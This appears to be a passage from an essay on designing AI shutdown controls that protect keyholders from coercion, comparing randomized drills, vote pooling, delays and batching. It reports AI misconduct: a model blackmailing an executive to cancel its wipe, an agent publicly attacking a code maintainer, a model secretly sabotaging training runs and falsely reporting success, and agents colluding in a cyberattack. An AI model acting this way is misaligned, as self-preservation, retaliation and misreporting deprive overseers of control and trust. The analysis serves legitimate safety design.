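The interviewers' script also told workers that the system made it safe to report, so some may have responded to this reassurance rather than to the randomness. The researchers think this is unlikely, because the same workers were no more likely than others to say "yes" to a fourth sensitive question that interviewers asked everyone directly. Some workers may also have misunderstood the system. About 9% wrongly answered at least one of two test questions, but the increases remained large when the researchers counted these workers' answers as "no".

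A newer trial should show how much the level of randomness matters. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to survey 5,377 workers and compare changing 20% of "no" answers (λ = 5) with changing 1% (λ = 100). If workers report as much at 1% as at 20%, even a little deniability may be enough for them, or they may not be thinking about probabilities. No results appear to be public yet.

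In the original experiment, survey answers were hidden and a report only changed the totals that senior managers received, so a supervisor had no intervention to notice and retaliate against. The results are good evidence that deniability makes frightened people more willing to speak, but the experiment didn't test whether deniability still works once the authority acts.

False complaints also limit how an employer can respond. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers, suggests mild steps such as sending a manager to a training seminar, because some of the accused managers are innocent. Waiting until several workers on a team complained would miss most affected teams. An estimated 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8% of those teams had a second. Rules that require several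 keyholders to agree have the same weakness.

### Random shutdowns and drills

Nobody appears to have tested random interventions as a way to protect people who control an AI, so this use is an inference from the research. Suppose the engineer's company attaches a device to her AI's off switch. Every Saturday morning, the device has a 10% chance of shutting the AI down for the weekend as an unannounced drill. It always shuts the AI down if she has asked it to, so λ is 10.

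The man threatening her brother still learns a lot from a shutdown. The AI stops on 10% of weekends if she obeys him and on every weekend if she doesn't, so his advantage is 0.90. His advantage equals her influence, as with a keyholder's vote, so only very frequent drills would bring his advantage close to zero.

Drills can still help a whistleblower by making the threat against her risky for the person making it. If he punishes her after every shutdown, he will sometimes punish her when she has done what he wanted. A blackmailer can reveal her secret only once, so he might lose his leverage after a drill even though she had obeyed him. He may decide that the threat isn't worth making.

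This is much less likely to deter a state that can easily imprison her relatives, or a violent man who doesn't mind hurting her brother without cause. If such a man makes the threat anyway, disobeying him raises the risk to her brother from 10% to 100%.

Drills at this rate would take the AI offline for about five weekends a year. A company that earned $1 million from the AI each weekend would lose about $5 million a year. For an AI that manages a hospital's power supply, even one drill could be too many. A company could reduce the cost by moving users to an older model during both drills and real shutdowns.

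Like an ordinary outage, a drill can hide a real shutdown only for as long as the drill lasts, so drills are better at hiding a short pause, such as one to inspect the AI, than a permanent shutdown. They would also test whether the off switch works.

The company has to commit to the drills before anyone makes a threat, because managers who know of no fault will want to skip a drill when the day comes. If the man expects them to skip it, he can again treat any shutdown as proof that she asked for it. If they skip drills only when the AI is especially busy, he can make his threat in the busiest week of the year. Managers also mustn't be able to check whether a shutdown is a drill and end it early, because any shutdown that continued would then be a real one.

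Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest building the randomness into how the authority receives reports. The witness privately chooses between two lotteries, which come up "intervene" with probabilities σ₁ and σ₀. The authority sees only the result and always acts on it. The engineer's off switch could work the same way, and independent inspectors could test the odds without learning which lottery she chose. The company could publish those odds, so the switch would not be the "secret lever" that Davidad wants to rule out.

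The device should make the draw itself. If the company told the engineer to roll a die every Saturday and stop the AI whenever she rolled a 1, the man could order her to ignore the die. Randomized response surveys have the same weakness.

An AI company shouldn't copy the policy of ignoring half of all reports. That policy can reduce corruption because officials behave better when they expect an investigation. But if an AI is already breaking into hospital computers, only an actual shutdown helps. The engineer could keep asking until her request succeeded, but three requests on the same day would raise σ₁ from 50% to 87.5% and λ from 9.7 to about 17, so she would lose much of the protection that ignoring some requests was meant to give her. It would be safer to act on every request and accept more drills.

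Staff might also mistake a real emergency for a drill and restart the AI without looking for the fault. If the engineer has to stop the AI for a genuine fault once every two years, there will be about ten drills for each real shutdown. The company should therefore require the same safety inspection before every restart. The drills could also hide a keyholder who stopped the AI for a bribe from a competitor, just as random investigations hide a malicious witness.

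### Repeated demands

A coercer can learn more by repeating his demand. Suppose a witness either reports the official in every round or never does, and the authority makes a separate random draw each time. Every intervention multiplies the odds that she is reporting him by λ, so n interventions in a row multiply them by λⁿ. If λ is 2 and he starts out thinking both possibilities are equally likely, the odds are 2 to 1 after one intervention, 32 to 1 after five, and more than 1,000 to 1 after ten.

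Under the best policy in the worked example, a round without an intervention lowers the odds that she is reporting him, multiplying them by about 0.53. If the official considers both interventions and their absence, his advantage is 0.45 after one round, 0.65 after two, 0.79 after five and 0.93 after ten. To keep the combined ratio for ten straight interventions at 9.7, the authority would have to keep λ at about 1.25 in each round. If it acted on every report, it would then have to intervene in about 80% of the cases without a report.

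Differential privacy, the standard that limits how much one person's data can change a published answer, uses the same kind of ratio. Its usual measure, ε, is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio allowed, so a λ of 9.7 corresponds to an ε of about 2.3. Multiplying the ratios over several rounds is the same as adding the values of ε. But differential privacy also limits what someone can learn when nothing happens. An authority that acts on every report can't meet that standard, because anyone who sees that it hasn't intervened knows that nobody reported anything.

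*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* considers an auditor who repeatedly chooses which organization to audit. With randomized response, the auditor sometimes follows a report and sometimes picks at random. At any fixed level of privacy, the auditor would have to choose almost at random from the first audit onward. Suppose there are 1,000 organizations and λ can't exceed 10. A reported organization can be only ten times as likely to face an audit as each of the other 999, so the auditor would choose it only about 1% of the time. Unlike the auditor, an AI company can stop several systems at once, so it would not have to ignore a request to hold a drill.

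Repetition is less of a problem for the engineer if she needs to disobey only once. Suppose the man forbids any shutdown for a whole year, the company holds drills on 10% of weekends, and she picks one weekend at random for a real shutdown. He will see about six shutdowns on average instead of five, and he can't tell which of them, if any, was hers. His advantage is about 0.17, compared with 0.90 if he forbids a shutdown on one particular weekend. But she would have to wait an average of six months for the weekend she picked, which is too long if the AI is already doing serious harm.

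## What the cases share and where AI shutdown differs

Random drills hide the engineer's shutdown well only if she lets the AI run for months first. With votes, delays and batches, too, whatever protects her also weakens or postpones her control over the AI. This trade-off follows from what the coercer can see, so better engineering can't remove it.

### The limit and its proof

Suppose a coercer forbids a correction and can see whether it happens. The correction happens with probability p₁ if the keyholder disobeys him and p₀ if she obeys, so her influence on it is p₁ − p₀.

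1. He uses a simple rule: if he sees no correction, he concludes that she obeyed.
2. When she has obeyed, he reaches this conclusion with probability 1 − p₀.
3. When she has disobeyed, he reaches it with probability 1 − p₁.
4. His advantage under this rule is (1 − p₀) − (1 − p₁) = p₁ − p₀.
5. He may know other things too, but he can ignore them, so his best rule does at least as well as this one.

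His advantage is therefore at least as large as her influence. If he demands a correction instead of forbidding one, he concludes on seeing it that she obeyed, and the subtraction gives the same result. The proof does not depend on encryption, the number of keyholders or why the AI might stop without her.

Voting researchers accept a similar floor, since Qiao and colleagues require only that the coercer learn no more than he would from the tally.

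If a keyholder's decision is to work with probability r and the coercer's advantage is to stay at or below δ, the correction must happen with probability at least r − δ even when she obeys the coercer. So nobody can have control that is both decisive and deniable over an event the coercer sees immediately. A design can only reduce her influence, delay the evidence or add other possible causes of the event.

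The limit applies separately at each moment, which is why a secret delay protects her only until her order takes effect.

If the coercer sees the correction only imperfectly, the minimum is the coerced person's influence multiplied by the difference between his detection rate and his false-alarm rate. He can see a full shutdown clearly, so imperfect detection doesn't lower the minimum in that case.

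### Why voters can have both

A voter can reach her goal and still hide what she did because Küsters and colleagues define the goal as casting a vote for her candidate, whether or not the candidate wins. In their study of paper ballots, they also count her as successful if she stays at home on the coercer's orders, because he would see her if she entered the voting booth. The engineer, however, would not think she had succeeded if she approved a shutdown and the AI kept running.

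This difference also affects whether defiance is worthwhile. Let G be the value that a keyholder places on stopping the AI and L the harm she suffers if the coercer punishes her. If he punishes her whenever the AI stops, disobeying changes her expected payoff by:

influence × (G − L)

Reducing a keyholder's influence shrinks the benefit and the danger of defying the coercer by the same factor. So if L is greater than G, she will give in whether she is the sole keyholder or one of five. A voter may also value an honest vote for its own sake, and that reason to defy the coercer doesn't shrink with her influence. For a keyholder who cares only about stopping the AI, pooling and randomization help mainly by making the coercer less likely to threaten her.

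### The methods compared

| Method | What it hides | Coercer it works against | Forced inaction or forced action | Cost in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling votes | Which keyholder decided | Someone who can't predict the other votes | Both | A lone keyholder can't stop the AI, unless one approval is enough |
| Staged response | That the demanded change didn't happen | Someone who can't test thoroughly or stay long | Mainly forced action | People may not trust that a real shutdown happened |
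| Delay | The effect, until the delay ends | Someone who must leave soon or whom the police can catch | Mainly forced action, because colleagues can cancel the change | The AI runs throughout the delay |
| Batching | When someone requested a correction, and sometimes who | Someone who can't tell similar corrections apart | Mainly forced inaction | The AI runs until the next batch |
| Randomization | Whether anyone requested the shutdown | Someone who loses by punishing an obedient person | Mainly forced inaction | Some real orders fail, or frequent drills interrupt the service |

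Pooling protects against both kinds of demand, but only while the evidence is about the group as a whole. In VAV, another paper voting scheme that Küsters and colleagues examined, each voter fills in three slips and takes home a copy of one. In the simplest version, the copy has a one-in-three chance of showing exactly whom she voted for. If voters reveal their copies, an onlooker's advantage never falls below one third, even with millions of voters. A record of who entered the office on Saturday could similarly identify one keyholder in a large group.

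Randomization gives people a much better excuse for defying an order not to act than for defying an order to act. If a coercer forbids a shutdown and the AI stops, he can't rule out a drill. But if he demands a shutdown and the AI keeps running, he knows that the engineer disobeyed, because her shutdown command would have worked. She would have an excuse only if the switch sometimes failed, which would be dangerous in an emergency.

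### A combined design

Designers can combine methods, as Petrie's chip licenses already do with pooling and delay. The following calculation combines pooling with randomization. Three of five keyholders must approve a shutdown, and each of the other four approves with probability q = 0.5. A device then carries out 50% of approved shutdowns and also stops the AI in 5% of the rounds that lack approval.

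With a simple vote, the threatened keyholder's influence would be 0.375. Here, approval raises the chance of a shutdown by only 45 percentage points, so the coercer's advantage is:

0.375 × (0.50 − 0.05) ≈ 0.17

The AI stops 36% of the time if she approves and 19% of the time if she doesn't. But half of the needed shutdowns fail in that round, even if all five keyholders agree.

They could keep resubmitting a failed order. After four rounds, 94% of approved shutdowns would have gone through, but the coercer's advantage would have risen to 0.28. Alternatively, the device could carry out every approved shutdown. To hold the coercer's advantage at 0.17, it would have to stop the AI in 55% of the rounds where no shutdown was approved, because his advantage depends only on the gap between the shutdown rates with and without approval.

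The device is least useful when the danger is obvious. If each of the other keyholders approves with probability 0.9, the vote alone limits the coercer's advantage to 0.05, and the AI stops more than 99% of the time once the threatened keyholder approves. Adding the device would reduce his advantage to 0.02 but cut the chance of a shutdown to 50%.

### When the AI makes the threat

The limit describes what a coercer can learn, but he must also be able to act on what he learns. An AI may lose that ability when it is shut down. In the 2025 blackmail experiment, Anthropic's model demanded that the fictional executive cancel a wipe planned for 5 p.m. If the model had arranged nothing in advance, it could not have carried out its threat after the wipe, even though it had identified who was responsible.

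A message scheduled for 5:01 p.m. would have survived the wipe. *The Law of Stop* points out that a model only produces instructions, while a separate program sends the emails or makes the payments. Stopping the model doesn't cancel instructions the program already has. A safe shutdown therefore includes finding scheduled tasks and revoking the program's passwords. Hiding who ordered the shutdown doesn't help against a punishment arranged this way, because it happens no matter who stopped the AI.

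Other agents could also carry out the threat. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents built a shared message board during a test, although the company had meant to isolate them from each other. Of these, 700 joined an attack on another company's systems. None of them threatened anyone over a shutdown, but a group with such a board could notice when a member stopped posting.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents carry credentials their owner can revoke, and that participating companies refuse any agent without them. An unauthorized copy would then have trouble spending money or signing contracts with those companies, but it might still be able to publish someone's secrets elsewhere.

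An AI can also regain its power after a shutdown if someone restarts it. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and saves its weights and current state. They argue that US law could still require an off-switch for hypothetical future AIs that might have legal rights.

A suspended AI can't punish anyone, but it might resume its threat after a restart. If it kept its memory, it could infer from the date that someone had stopped it. Restarts can come quickly. Anthropic took no more than three weeks to bring back the models it withdrew in June 2026. Before any restart, reviewers should check whether the AI had threatened anyone and whether its original fault was gone.

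Deleting the AI would stop that copy from punishing anyone later, but investigators would lose evidence. Deletion might also encourage other AIs to resist. Alexander and Simon suggest that an advanced AI may cooperate less if people can delete it whenever they like. If they are right, credibly promising to suspend the AI instead of deleting it would give it less reason to threaten anyone.

A partial correction doesn't even suspend the threat. An AI that has lost access to payments but can still send email will discover the restriction the next time it tries to pay for something, and can retaliate immediately.

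An AI might also threaten someone into shutting it down. *The Law of Stop* describes theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley showing that agents that meet certain conditions will often try to prevent their own shutdown, or in some cases to cause it. If a keyholder refused to shut down an AI that was threatening her, the AI would know she had disobeyed and could still act.

Training has made the blackmail seen in 2025 much less common. Anthropic reduced such misbehavior to zero in its tests by training Claude on conversations about users' ethical dilemmas. heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this evaluation.

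But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) still found other kinds of misconduct in leading models. It also recounts a real case in which an AI agent tried to contribute code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. The agent did not have to infer who had made the decision.

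### When punishment is costly or comes too late

A human coercer may gain nothing by punishing the engineer once the AI has stopped, and he risks arrest. His threat is credible only if he is angry or wants other people to fear him. Chassang and Padró i Miquel note that a corrupt official can't publicly promise to retaliate without incriminating himself. He can make the promise only to the witness, so few people will know if he breaks it.

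This reasoning gives little reassurance if punishment is easy. On eBay, buyers and sellers used to rate each other, so a seller could respond to a complaint by giving the buyer a bad rating. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a 2002 study in which 99.1% of ratings were positive, and they attribute this to threats of retaliation. A bad rating is a mild punishment, but it was easy to give, and the seller knew who had complained.

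A successful bribe costs the coercer more than a successful threat, because he has to pay the person who obeys. Paying the engineer $10,000 for every weekend that the AI stays on would cost him $500,000 over 50 weekends, while a threat might cost him almost nothing if she believes it.

The leak also does less harm if the keyholder and her family are safe before the coercer sees the effect. Even an urgent shutdown can leave some time for this. The government's order of June 2026 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Those four and a half hours could be enough to move someone to safety, if the company had a plan ready.

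The same episode suggests that the reasons for a major shutdown won't stay secret for long. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, but within a day Axios had reported that a warning from Amazon prompted the decision and that at least five other companies had also called officials. Amazon can withstand publicity much better than an engineer can, so her protection shouldn't depend on secrecy.

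### The case for open shutdowns

People an AI has endangered need to be able to confirm that it has stopped. Other companies may be running the same model and need to stop it too.

Openness can also make people quicker to act. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston. *The Law of Stop* recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the button. When the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two accidents can't prove that the campaign worked, but a stop switch is unlikely to help if people don't know they're allowed to use it.

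Whoever orders a shutdown should also have to justify it, because it can harm people who depend on the AI. Anthropic objected that the June 2026 order cut off a service for hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow way around its safeguards. It wanted any such power to be used through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *The Law of Stop* recommends that emergency orders state their reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and receive prompt review. None of this is possible if a company passes off a deliberate shutdown as an outage.

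*Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes recording the exact times when someone revokes an agent's authority and when the agent stops. This would expose a company that was slow to act. But a coercer who got hold of the record would know whether the order came before or after his threat, so a keyholder could no longer use a batch to hide its date.

The most serious objection to disguise is that an AI might use it too. In a simulated AI laboratory, Lynch and colleagues assigned Gemini 3.1 Pro to run a training experiment it had objected to. It secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced the key data with zeros, so the training appeared to finish normally but didn't make the intended change. It reported success and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked detailed questions. If a company routinely staged changes to fool coercers, its staff would be used to changes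 that only appeared to have happened, and would find this kind of sabotage harder to notice.

### The case for disguise

A fast switch doesn't help if the only person who can use it is too frightened to. If she obeys someone who is coercing her to keep the AI running, the public gets neither a quick shutdown nor an honest account of one. Openness would then protect people from an AI only if no dangerous person wanted to keep it running.

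Nobody knows how often this happens. *The Law of Stop* examined 1,213 incidents of harm by AI and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Where a stop was possible, the paper identified a lack of legal authority or technical capacity as the obstacle. This suggests that threats are not the main problem today. But a keyholder who gave in to a threat would be unlikely to report it, so incident records can't show that coercion is rare.

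Some illustrative numbers can help estimate how common coercion would have to be to justify disguising every shutdown. Assume that a faulty AI runs for 30 days unless its keyholder stops it. With an open switch, an unthreatened keyholder stops it immediately, but a threatened one dares to only 10% of the time. A disguised shutdown takes two days, but 80% of threatened keyholders are willing to use it.

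Disguising a shutdown reduces the average time the AI keeps running from 27 days to 7.6 when the keyholder is under threat, but adds two days when the keyholder is not. Disguising every shutdown therefore reduces the total running time only if more than about 9% of keyholders who need to stop an AI are under threat. If the share is 1%, the company should use open shutdowns by default and give threatened keyholders a separate way to get help.

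A company can also be open about a shutdown without naming who ordered it. Anyone can press an escalator's stop button, and *The Law of Stop* notes that it may be impossible to find out later who did. An AI company could announce that it stopped its AI deliberately and explain why, while showing the individual votes only to independent reviewers. This seems better than inventing an outage, because the public would learn what it needs to know and nobody would have to lie.

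The explanation could still identify someone. If only one engineer had seen a particular test result, publishing it would reveal who raised the alarm. The company could first ask another team to reproduce the result, though that would take time.

### Separate rules for minor corrections and emergencies

Machine safety standards distinguish between cutting the power immediately and stopping a machine in a controlled way. Barnett and colleagues likewise treat emergency shutdowns separately from planned halts. Their examples of emergencies are an AI acting on its own against its operators' wishes and a large cyberattack that uses AI.

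Minor corrections can wait for a batch, and in an obvious emergency the other keyholders act too, which makes any one person's action somewhat harder to identify. Neither helps when only one person has noticed a serious danger, because it is too urgent to wait for a batch and her colleagues have no reason yet to stop the AI.

Random inspections would partly close this gap. Suppose inspectors pause the AI for an hour at random times, three times a week on average, and shut it down if they find a serious fault. The pauses would take it offline less than 2% of the time. If inspectors found the fault every time, a faulty AI would have a 95% chance of being off within a week, even if the engineer obeyed the man threatening her brother.

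If she shut it down herself and he checked only once, at the end of the week, his advantage would be 0.05. If he checked after one day, it would be 0.65, and after one hour it would be 0.98. The inspections would find faults quickly, but they couldn't hide an immediate shutdown from someone watching closely. They would also miss a fault that only the engineer knew how to recognize.

If emergency and routine corrections follow separate rules, the coercer could order a keyholder to label a dangerous fault as minor so that its correction waits for the next batch. Any keyholder should therefore be able to move a correction onto the emergency route, but taking it off should require more than one person. The coercer could also infer from a change between scheduled releases that somebody had declared an emergency.
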